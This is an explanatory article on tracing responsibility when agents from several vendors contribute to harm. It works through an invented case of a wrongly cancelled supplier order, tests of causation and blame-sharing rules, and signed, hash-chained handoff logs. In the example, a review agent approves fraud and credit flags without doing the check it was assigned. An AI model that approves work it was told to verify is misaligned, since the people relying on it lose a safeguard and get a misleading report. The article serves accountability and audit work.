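# Tracing which vendor's agent caused harm in a multi-agent enterprise pipeline

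## What a multi-vendor agent pipeline is and what an investigator must find out

A multi-vendor agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents from different companies that pass work to one another to complete one business task, such as vetting a supplier, settling an insurance claim or booking a trip. When the result harms someone, an investigator has to work back along the chain to find out which agents took part and which of the companies behind them should be held responsible for the loss. The law has long experience of accidents with several contributors, but in these pipelines the contributors are software that may behave differently from one run to the next, and each company tends to hold only its own share of the evidence.

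### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is a large language model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes those steps as a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot answering a single question. For example, a credit agent might search a company register, find two firms with the same name, search a second database to tell them apart, and then return a rating. An error can occur at any of those steps, and someone who sees only the rating cannot tell which.

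When a task needs several agents, one of them often serves as the orchestrator, which splits the task and assigns the parts to the others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a group might produce a financial report. The orchestrator has one agent collect market news and company filings. A second agent extracts revenue and income from the filings, a third runs code on those figures to find trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. If the second agent misreads a revenue figure, the third will correctly analyse the wrong number, and the mistake will appear in the orchestrator's summary.

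A handoff is the point at which one agent passes instructions, data or results to another. What is passed depends on how the developers set it up. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two arrangements. A specialist agent can take over the conversation, or a main agent can call the specialist as a tool and keep control of the final answer. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for the first arrangement, but the wider sense, which covers both, is more convenient for an investigator. A specialist that takes over sees the entire previous conversation by default, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, but a developer can add a filter that removes parts of it, such as all the tool calls. With the tool calls removed, the specialist receives a conclusion without the searches that led to it.

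Information also goes missing when nobody has filtered it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when every finding passes through the orchestrator, critical details often get lost or summarised away after a few handoffs. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The text is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had sent a form with fixed fields, the empty ones would have stopped the booking, and an investigator could have seen what was missing.

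Two open standards let agents and tools from different companies connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose agent reads its stock system through MCP and orders ingredients from suppliers' agents through A2A.

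The A2A protocol is designed to treat the agent at the other end as opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The caller gets a card describing the agent, a task number, the states that the task passes through ("working", "completed", "failed" and so on) and whatever the task produced. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Jones and Blount present this as a strength, since a customer's software needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. This is a sensible way to build software, but it means that an investigator cannot learn from the caller's own records why the other company's agent returned what it did.

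The number of companies running such pipelines is less certain than marketing suggests. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which the median enterprise was using three orchestration platforms at once, partly because companies did not fully trust any single vendor. Yet when Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. Both findings can be true because a company can have three platforms without connecting the agents on them. Reid and colleagues did find chains of narrow stages, often with one agent active at a time, and a growing trade in ready-made agents from outside suppliers. A company could easily combine the two by building a pipeline from a few narrow agents supplied by different vendors.

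### The companies behind one pipeline

Several kinds of company can stand behind a single run, and one company may fill more than one role.

| Role | What the company does | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and serves the language model inside an agent | Requests to the model and its replies, for as long as the provider keeps them |
| Agent vendor | Builds and sells the agent, often on another company's model | The agent's instructions, tool calls and intermediate steps, if the vendor hosts the agent |
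| Tool or cloud provider | Supplies the databases, software and servers that agents use | Requests that reached its own systems |
| Integrator | Connects the agents and writes the rules for passing work between them | The design, and often nothing of later runs |
| Deployer | Puts the pipeline to work in its business | What its orchestrator sent out and got back |

None of the parties in the table sees the whole run. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argued that lawmakers should require a log of every handoff, and pointed out that a deployer may not even know which agents ran on its behalf. An orchestrator can choose specialist agents during the task, in which case no human picked the combination.

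Outsourcing work does not necessarily transfer responsibility for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes the technical interface between companies from what it calls the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. It argues that the interface can move while the accountability boundary stays in place. If a manufacturer buys credit checks from an outside vendor's agent, whether the duty to answer for a wrong check also moves to the vendor depends on the manufacturer's contracts, professional rules and whether the vendor could take on that duty in practice.

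### The cancelled order

In an invented case, a manufacturer, the deployer, uses a pipeline of agents to vet its suppliers. Vendor A's agent screens for fraud and Vendor B's agent assesses credit. A flag from either one cancels a supplier's order unless Vendor C's review agent, whose job is to check flags, stops the cancellation. Vendor A's agent wrongly flags one supplier for fraud, Vendor B's agent wrongly flags the same supplier as a credit risk, and Vendor C's agent passes both flags without checking them. The orchestrator cancels the order, and the supplier loses $600,000.

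The supplier's lawyers will want to know who should pay. Before anyone can answer that, an investigator needs to know which agents acted, what passed between them, and what made a difference to the outcome. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the next, and identifying the faulty agent doesn't establish which company owes the money.

An investigator who establishes that all three vendors' agents ran in the expected order on the day of the cancellation knows which agents acted, but must still find out what Vendor C's agent received. It may have received the two flags together with the evidence behind them, in which case it failed to use material it had. Or a filter like the one in OpenAI's software may have removed the evidence and passed on only the flags, in which case whoever designed the handoff left the agent with no evidence to check.

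If the investigator also has a complete trace, the ordered record of what each agent received, produced and did in the run, it will show both wrong flags. Vendor A's and Vendor B's agents were both at fault, but removing either flag alone would not have saved the order, because the other would still have cancelled it. A proper check by Vendor C's agent would have saved the order, provided that it would have exposed both errors, which someone would have to show. The orchestrator was certainly involved, since no cancellation would have gone out without its instruction, but it did just what the manufacturer had configured it to do and nobody would call it faulty.

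An investigator who knows which agent made the difference still may not know which company should pay. Review agents, for example, have a known weakness. According to Anthropic, a verifier told only to check that the work is good, with no criteria for what "good" means, will rubber-stamp whatever it receives. If Vendor C sold its agent as a finished product with instructions that vague, the failure looks like Vendor C's. If the integrator or the manufacturer wrote the instructions and Vendor C supplied only the software to run them, the failure looks like that of whoever wrote them. The agents' messages and actions could be identical in both cases, so the investigator needs contracts, set-up files and emails from months before the run to tell them apart.

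### Who can see what

Reid and colleagues use "attribution" to mean working out which agents brought about an outcome and which principals authorised those agents to act. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. An investigator may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. In their framework, the difficulty of each task depends on how much governance the agents share, and they sort deployments into three tiers on that basis.

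**One organisation governs every agent.** Reid and colleagues consider both jobs manageable in this case, given the right preparation. They list three ways the search for the causal agent can still fail. The record may be incomplete or fragmented. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm emerged from many actions that were each reasonable, which they call diffuse causation. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve, and say that only the participating agents together can be responsible for diffuse harm. The claim about record-keeping is hard to accept for the second problem, because adding to a record that is already complete will not identify the decisive step. In the cancelled order, for example, the log can contain all three failures and people will still disagree about which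 one counts.

An investigator may also fail to find the principal for more mundane reasons. Several agents may share one service account, one agent may serve many people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company's identity system may not tie the agent to a named owner. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same product can do different things. They also recommend that companies decide in advance who will be accountable, so that accountability does not depend entirely on identifying one decisive agent afterward.

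A footnote in the Gradient Institute report suggests that the cancelled order belongs in this tier even though it involves three outside vendors. Where a vendor runs the agent or its model, the report treats the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent, rather than each deploying their own. On that reading, the manufacturer governs the whole pipeline, because it chose the agents, set their tasks and can switch them off. But this authority does not give it access to the vendors' internal logs. If the vendors host their own agents and return only results, the manufacturer can see about as much of the pipeline as an outsider, despite having full control of it on paper.

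**Several organisations share agreed rules.** Each participant can log what its own agents do, but the logs stay inside that organisation and by default nobody can join them up. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. They propose that each company keep its own segment of the record and sign it cryptographically so that others can detect any later change. A shared identity system would link the segments and tie every agent to a principal. They note that a signature commits the signer to the accuracy of the record but does not prove that the action took place. Suppose that Vendor B's signed log includes a note of low confidence attached to the credit flag, and Vendor C's signed log of the same handoff has no such note. The signatures establish what each vendor has vouched for, but they do not resolve the contradiction.

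**On the open internet, no authority has the standing to issue identities to all agents.** An agent there may deal with others whose owners it cannot identify. Reid and colleagues conclude that attribution fails without identity, because a log entry is useful only if someone can tie it to the agent that produced it. An agent can misbehave and return under a new name. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who host agents themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to use an identifier.

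When intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the company had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic as the responsible vendor and ask OpenAI to step in, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). The connection emerged only when two separate investigations were brought together. *Who Owns This Agent?* acknowledges that human attackers cause the same difficulty, and attributes the new urgency to agents acting at machine speed across many outside systems, sometimes when no operator intends harm.

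A business pipeline can end up in this situation without anyone deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues caution that a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers changes once the other side starts using an agent. If the supplier in the cancelled order had answered the manufacturer's questions through its own agent, and that agent had sent Vendor B's agent an outdated balance sheet, the company claiming the 600,000 dollars would hold part of the evidence about the wrong credit flag.

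## What it means to cause harm when several agents contributed

Even if everyone agrees on the facts of the cancelled order, including that a proper check by Vendor C's agent would have exposed both errors, the investigator still needs a test of causation to decide who caused the supplier's loss. The tests in use give different results in this case.

The case is easier to follow as a formula. Let A mean that Vendor A's agent flags the supplier, B that Vendor B's agent flags it, and C that Vendor C's agent skips the check. Then:

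harm = (A or B) and C

All three things happened. Each test compares what happened with what would have happened if one or more of them had not.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. To apply it, the investigator removes one act, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the harm would still have happened. Either flag alone would have cancelled the order, so removing just one would not have prevented the cancellation, and C's skipped check is the only but-for cause.

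The answer is sensible for C but not for A and B. The orchestrator would not have cancelled the order without at least one false flag, yet each vendor can avoid blame by pointing to the other's flag. This harm is overdetermined, meaning it had two or more causes, each enough by itself (here, once the check had failed). In Halpern's example, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire that either would have started alone, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

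Sometimes the but-for test finds no cause at all. Suppose the integrator's filter removed the evidence behind the flags before they reached Vendor C's agent, and the agent would have ignored the evidence anyway. Fixing only the filter or only the agent would not have saved the order, so none of the four failures is a but-for cause of the $600,000 loss. The problem is familiar in law, and Wright (2001) devotes a section to overdetermined cases of multiple omissions.

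### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test was designed for cases like these. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright put the test forward in a 1985 article, building on earlier work by the legal scholars Hart and Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without that act.

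A's flag and C's skipped check form one such set, because together they were enough to cancel the order and neither was enough alone. B's flag and C's skipped check form another. All three failures are therefore causes, and in the version with the filter all four are. *The Utility of the NESS Test* proposes that Scottish courts adopt the NESS test in place of the but-for test and its exceptions.

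Halpern mainly objects that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". A's flag and C's skipped check were enough only if the orchestrator was running, the manufacturer's staff did not step in, and so on, and it is unclear where the list should stop. NESS is also limited in practice because it puts the three vendors on the same footing, although only Vendor C could have saved the order alone.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

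Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl address the vagueness by defining causes relative to a model, which consists of variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. The formula for the cancelled order is a small example. Their original definition, from 2001, allowed an investigator to test an act under imagined changes to the other variables. If B had not flagged, the cancellation would have depended on A's flag, so A's flag is a cause. It was hard to decide which imagined changes to allow, and counterexamples kept appearing.

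Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. An investigator may now hold other variables fixed only at the values they really had. A set of events is a cause of the harm if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the harm all occurred.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the harm, perhaps with some other variables frozen at their actual values.
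3. No smaller set of those events would do.

C's skipped check meets the definition on its own. A's flag does not, because B's flag, frozen at its actual value, still cancels the order. The two flags meet the definition together, because changing both saves the order and changing only one does not. Halpern calls each flag "part of a cause" and remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The definition therefore distinguishes a cause from part of a cause, which NESS does not. If the orchestrator had needed both flags before cancelling, each flag would have been a cause by itself.

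Halpern also applies the definition to two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If 50 is enough, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, the first company is the sole cause under the modified definition, but under the older versions, whether the second is also a cause depends on whether the first could have dumped some intermediate amount. The same difficulty would arise in a pipeline that cancels orders when the agents' risk scores total more than a threshold. Under the older definitions, whether Vendor B's agent caused the cancellation could depend on whether Vendor A's agent was able to return a score of 40 or only 0 and 100, which would be an odd basis for Vendor B's liability.

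Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one. He accepts that two reasonable models of the same events can yield different causes. He counts this as an advantage, because people then argue about which model describes the events better, as they already do in court.

### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

The tests so far give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the least number of other changes needed before the act becomes a but-for cause. An act that is not a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition gets 0. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive,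 so each vote has degree 1/6.

In the cancelled order, C's skipped check is a but-for cause without any changes, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. A's flag becomes a but-for cause after one change, removing B's flag, so k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. B's flag also has a degree of 1/2.

There is some evidence that people judge this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on groups playing a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. Halpern notes later experiments suggesting that people also consider how many different ways an act could have become decisive. He calls the measure "naive" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2 to the power k, which gives the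 same answer for two false flags but would put each at 1/4 instead of 1/3 when there are three.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible before acting. Suppose Vendor A thought the review agent had a 90% chance of catching any false flag and never considered that Vendor B's agent might raise one too. Vendor A's false flag would be decisive in the remaining 10% of situations, so its degree of blame is 0.1. The supplier's lawyers would argue that Vendor A should have known the review agent approved everything, which would bring the degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from either what Vendor A believed or what it should have known, and leave the choice to a court.

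The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where its purpose is to divide a joint gain or cost among the people who produced it. Each participant gets its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. For the cancelled order, start with three agents that all behave properly and let them fail one after another. There are six possible orders. In each, exactly one failure completes the harm:

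| Order of failure | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the harm in four of the six orders, and A and B each complete it in one. C's share is therefore 2/3, or $400,000, and A and B's shares are 1/6 each, or $100,000 apiece.

The Shapley shares add up to one because every order assigns the whole harm to one agent, and averaging does not change the total. The degrees of responsibility add up to two because each degree measures how close one act came to being decisive, and several acts can be fully decisive at once. In the 6–5 election, for example, the degrees of the six winning votes add up to six. Nothing in the definition supports halving the degrees here to make them add up to one. Doing so would give C $300,000 and the others $150,000 each, which differs from the Shapley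 split.

Neither set of numbers is a legal share. A court dividing a loss usually considers who was careless, who owed a duty to whom and what the contracts provide. The formula includes none of these factors, so it would give the same numbers whether Vendor A had tested its agent for a year or never tested it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternative actions open to each party.

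### Changing the facts of the case

**One flag arrives first.** Suppose the orchestrator reads A's flag at 10:02, gets it past Vendor C's agent and cancels the order. B's flag arrives at 10:05 and the orchestrator never reads it, though it would have acted on it if the order had still been active. Philosophers call this preemption. Most people would say that A's flag caused the cancellation and B's did not, but A's flag fails the but-for test, since without it the orchestrator would have cancelled the order three minutes later because of B's flag.

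NESS has trouble here too. In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem to form a sufficient set for her death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the smaller set was still sufficient, because Pamela would either live long enough for the poison to kill her or die before then. B's unread flag raises the same problem as the poisoned tea.

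The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the intuitive answer if the model has a variable for whether B's flag triggered the cancellation. B's flag did not trigger it. If the investigator holds that variable at its actual value and removes A's flag, the order survives, so A's flag is a cause. Removing B's flag never saves the order, whichever variables are held at their actual values. B's degree of responsibility therefore falls to 0, while A's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator may consider a situation in which B's flag was the only one and still failed to cancel the order. The Shapley value stays the same, because it depends only on which combinations of failures would have led to a cancellation, and those have not changed. Vendor B would still owe $100,000 for a flag that the orchestrator never opened.

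According to Halpern, showing that one act preempted another requires a fact that would have been different if the other act had been the cause, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body. For the cancelled order, that fact could be when the orchestrator opened each flag. A log entry reading only "supplier flagged" would not be enough.

**An agent fails to act.** Vendor C's agent did nothing, but doing nothing can be a cause. Halpern discusses a hospital patient, Billy, who stays ill because his doctor forgets to treat him. Treatment would have cured him, so the omission is a but-for cause. But the same is true of the other 99 doctors in the hospital, who didn't treat him either. Likewise, the manufacturer's purchasing staff could have checked the flags, and perhaps so could the company that provides the agents' models.

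Halpern, working with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, solves this by ranking situations by how normal they are. An investigator may consider only situations at least as normal as the one that occurred. Doctors normally treat their own assigned patients and not someone else's, so only Billy's doctor is a cause. Norms can come from statistics, morality, law or a contract. Vendor C sold its agent to check flags, so a situation where the agent checked them is more normal than what happened. Halpern concedes that whoever builds the model has enough freedom in choosing the ranking to make any causal claim false in the model. In practice, the vendors' lawyers would argue over what the review agent was supposed to do, and that seems to be the right question for them to dispute.

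When the harm involves an omission, responsibility also depends on what the missing act would have achieved. Suppose that a proper check would have exposed A's error but not B's, perhaps because the credit data looked bad even on close inspection. B's flag could then cancel the order whatever Vendor C's agent did, while A's flag could do so only if C's agent skipped its check. C's degree of responsibility drops from 1 to 1/2, the same as the other two. The Shapley shares of B and C swap, so B gets 2/3 and C gets 1/6, which shifts $300,000 from Vendor C to Vendor B.

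**An agent passes on bad content.** If a fourth vendor's agent forwards flags to the orchestrator without altering them, and no flag can reach the orchestrator without this relay, then the relay is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, just like the skipped check. The Shapley value gives the relay and Vendor C 5/12 each, and Vendors A and B 1/12 each. The fourth vendor would owe $250,000 even though its agent was the only one that did its job. That is five times as much as Vendor A or Vendor B would owe, whose agents each raised a false flag.

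No court would accept that a relay caused harm merely by forwarding flags. Under the ranking of normality, a relay that withholds flags is less normal than one that forwards them, so the investigator may not test causation by imagining that the relay withheld them, and the relay no longer counts as a cause. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system that computes these degrees, uses a milder remedy and labels an agent a "conduit" if it only relayed what it received. Either remedy depends on knowing that forwarding was the agent's whole job. If the contract also required the relay to reject flags that came without evidence, it failed to check them, much like Vendor C's agent.

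Adding the relay to the model did not change the other three vendors' degrees, but it halved A's and B's Shapley shares. Because the shares divide a fixed total, they depend on which other parties are included, so every vendor has a reason to get more parties added.

### What a rule for sharing blame cannot do

Perhaps some better rule would avoid these problems. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied agents that act over a series of steps toward a common goal. They measured the gap between the best result that the agents could have achieved together and the result they did achieve, and compared rules for dividing the blame for that gap. Four of the properties they wanted are:

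- **Efficiency.** The blame adds up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent that contributes nothing to the gap gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity.** With the other agents' behaviour fixed, an agent gets no more blame for behaving in a way that leads to an equal or better result.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule for assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The conflict appears in a pipeline with two screening agents and no review agent, where either agent's flag cancels the order. If only Vendor B's agent raises a false flag, invariance gives Vendor A no blame and efficiency gives Vendor B all of it. If both agents raise false flags, symmetry and efficiency require an even split, so A's blame rises from zero to half. Performance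 monotonicity forbids that increase, because B's false flag alone would have cancelled the order and A's made the result no worse.

If a rule only has to divide a past loss, performance monotonicity looks like the easiest property to give up, since a false flag is still a false flag when another agent has raised one too. It is harder to give up if the rule is also meant to encourage good behaviour. In one experiment, one agent steered through a grid with hazards and a second, rather like a review agent, could override it but took a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and the accuracy of that model was varied. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could have received less blame with an inaccurate model than with a correct one.

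The Shapley value is the only rule that combines efficiency and symmetry with a further property, that an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared it with several others. Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, which amounts to the but-for test in the cancelled order. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination of the other agents equal weight. Average participation, their own proposal, looks at each group of agents that could have improved the result and splits the blame for that improvement equally among the members who matter. Applied to the supplier's $600,000, the rules give these results (rounded to the nearest thousand):

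| Rule | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $0 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Shapley value | $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Banzhaf index | $150,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Average participation | $114,000 | $114,000 | $200,000 | $429,000 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is loss, a fault that Triantafyllou and colleagues also found in their experiments. Marginal contribution matches the total loss here only by coincidence. In an experiment where any one of four agents could have fixed the problem alone, it assigned full blame to each of them, and where two had to act together, it assigned none. Average participation never assigns more blame than there is loss, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies only when a change in behaviour leaves the list of agents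 that matter unchanged. However, it leaves $171,000 of the supplier's loss unassigned.

All these rules require the investigator to know how each agent behaved. For cases where this is in doubt, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose Blackstone consistency, which means that no agent should get more blame merely because the evidence is incomplete. The name comes from the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to meet this standard is to work out an agent's blame under every plausible version of events and assign it only the smallest amount. Suppose nobody can establish whether Vendor B's agent raised a flag. If it did, the Shapley shares are the same as before. If it did not, A and C get half each. The smallest shares are therefore $100,000 for A, nothing for B and $300,000 for C. The supplier bears the remaining $200,000,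 although it did nothing wrong and had no control over the records.

### Whether the chain has an end

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that such problems have a single solution. He starts from Promise Theory, a framework he helped develop, in which an agent can make commitments only about its own behaviour. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, which holds that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because the receiver was free to refuse. In the cancelled order, Vendor C's agent could have refused the flags, the orchestrator could have refused to act on them, and the manufacturer could have declined to use the pipeline. Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

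Holding the receiving agent responsible for acting on a mistake is a useful corrective to the habit of blaming whoever made the first one, but it assumes the receiver had a real choice. An orchestrator that gets only a flag and a status from another company's agent can't tell a good flag from a bad one. It could refuse everything, but then the pipeline would be pointless.

Burgess claims that when many agents are involved, responsibility may not trace back to any one logical stopping point, because the parties may not all reason from the same axioms. He thinks investigators will occasionally find one culprit but will more often have to settle for a compromise. He grants that they can trace behaviour to particular agents if they can establish in enough detail what each agent had promised to do.

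Graded answers meet part of this objection because they do not require the causal chain to end anywhere. Suppose Vendors A and B both built their agents on one provider's model, and a defect in the model produced both false flags. Neither flag is a but-for cause, but the defect is, with degree 1, because there would have been no flags without it. (Halpern works through the same structure, in which one event causes two others that are each enough for the outcome.) Vendor C's degree is still 1, and A's and B's are still 1/2. The investigator can also assign a degree to the data behind the defect without changing the earlier ones. Du and Chen make the related point that these degrees are not shares of the outcome and need not sum to one.

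The other part of the objection still holds. Someone has to choose the variables and decide what counts as normal, and the theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues supports Burgess on the axioms, at least for anyone who wants to assign shares. But an explicit model makes the disagreement easier to locate. If Vendor A's lawyers object to a degree of 1/2, they have to identify the variable or equation they would change, and the investigator can then look for evidence about it.

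## What logs and provenance records can show

Several answers so far depended on small facts about the run, such as whether Vendor C's agent received the evidence behind the flags or which flag the orchestrator opened first. No human was watching at the time, so an investigator has to get these facts from records the software made during the run.

### Traces and spans

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs. The first program to handle the request gives it a random trace identifier. Each piece of work on the request then produces a span, an entry with its own identifier, start and end times, and some labelled facts. A span also includes the identifier of its parent, which is the span for the work that called it. An investigator collects every span with the same trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree. For the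 cancelled order, the top span would be the orchestrator's vetting task, with one child for each call to a vendor's agent. Vendor A's span might have its own children for searches of a company register.

The tree covers several companies only if the manufacturer's orchestrator sends the trace identifier with each request, and Vendor A's software puts it on its own spans and later hands those spans over. If Vendor A starts a fresh trace instead, the manufacturer can see that a call to Vendor A's agent began at 10:01 and returned 40 seconds later, but not what happened in between. A parent link shows only that one step called another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace does not record which earlier results a step relied on, so an investigator has to infer that.

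OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for tracing data. Its older conventions cover web requests, remote procedure calls and database queries, but they had no span (a record of one operation) for calling an agent, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add one, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model requested, the model that answered, the conversation and the number of tokens (word fragments) read and written. They also separate calls to remote agents from calls to agents running inside the same program. An investigator can use the remote calls to find where one company's records probably stop and another's begin.

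The conventions make recording message content optional, so a developer has to switch on recording of the agent's instructions and the messages it received. Without that, the manufacturer could establish that Vendor C's agent ran, but not what it read. The manufacturer might still be able to tell from the token count whether the agent received the evidence behind the two flags, since the flags would take perhaps fifty tokens alone and several thousand with their evidence.

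OpenTelemetry warns that the field for the model's provider may not match the actual provider, because many hosting platforms offer other companies' models through OpenAI's interface. The agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, as TinyFish notes in a commentary on OpenTelemetry's conventions.

These names are not yet settled. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them, still marked "Development", to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Monitoring products have adopted them anyway. Honeycomb, for instance, groups several agents' spans by the conversation identifier, which it requires on every span in a conversation.

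### A handoff record for the cancelled order

A record made for an investigator would need more than these defaults. Here is what one might contain for the handoff to Vendor C's review agent, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Vendor C review agent, version 3.2.1, copy 7 | Whether this was the version that Vendor C had tested |
| Model and version | The dated release that answered, and who hosted it | Whether several agents shared one defective model |
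| Duty assigned | "Check each flag against its evidence. Stop the cancellation if evidence is missing." Written by the integrator | Whether skipping the check broke a duty, and who set the duty |
| Full input | Two flags and the supplier's name, no attachments | Whether the agent had anything to check |
| Tool calls | None | Whether the agent looked for evidence itself |
| Output | "Approved" | What the orchestrator acted on |
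| Time | Received 10:01:50, answered 10:01:52 | The order of events |

From these entries, the investigator can tell that something removed the evidence before the handoff and that Vendor C's agent approved the flags anyway, violating an instruction that covered exactly this situation. If the log lacked the input field, Vendor C could blame the filter and the integrator could blame the agent, and the log would be consistent with both accounts.

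Ordinary traces are less likely to have the duty field than any other. An agent's instructions approximate its duties, but they may differ from what its vendor promised in the contract. Du and Chen measured how much this field matters by testing Audita, where companies register each agent's duties in advance. When they changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts of each incident fixed, the finding about who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of incidents.

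### Sealing a record against changes

Debugging logs work well for developers fixing their own software because they trust whoever wrote the log, but opposing parties in a lawsuit lack that trust. Du and Chen point out that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries or whether any are missing. If the manufacturer's log shows that Vendor C's agent received all the evidence, Vendor C can answer that the manufacturer's engineers had access to the database and a motive to edit it. Nian and colleagues note that a step that never happened looks the same in a log as one that nobody recorded, unless the software marks the start and end of each phase.

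Cryptography can remove much of this doubt. Audita does it in four steps, most of them borrowed from older systems:

1. **Sign each message.** Vendor B's agent signs its flag with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing one character of the flag makes the check fail. The manufacturer cannot invent a flag from Vendor B, and Vendor B cannot plausibly deny one that it signed.
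2. **Cite the messages acted on.** Each message includes the hash of every message it responds to. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission. If the orchestrator's cancellation cites Vendor A's flag and not Vendor B's, the orchestrator has attested to which flag it acted on.
3. **Chain the entries.** Each new entry in the log includes a hash of what came before. If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6.
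4. **Give every party the same root.** At fixed intervals, the recorder hashes the messages' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. For four messages with hashes h1 to h4, and H for the hash function, it is:

root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

The fourth step makes up for a weakness in the third. A company that holds the only copy of a chained log can edit entry 5 and then recompute everything after it. Once the vendors, the insurer and the regulator all hold the root, they can detect such an edit because the edited log would produce a different root. They cannot read the messages from the root. To prove that the third message was in the log, its holder shows the message, h4 and H(h1, h2), and anyone can recompute the root from those. For a log of a thousand messages, the proof needs only about ten hashes.

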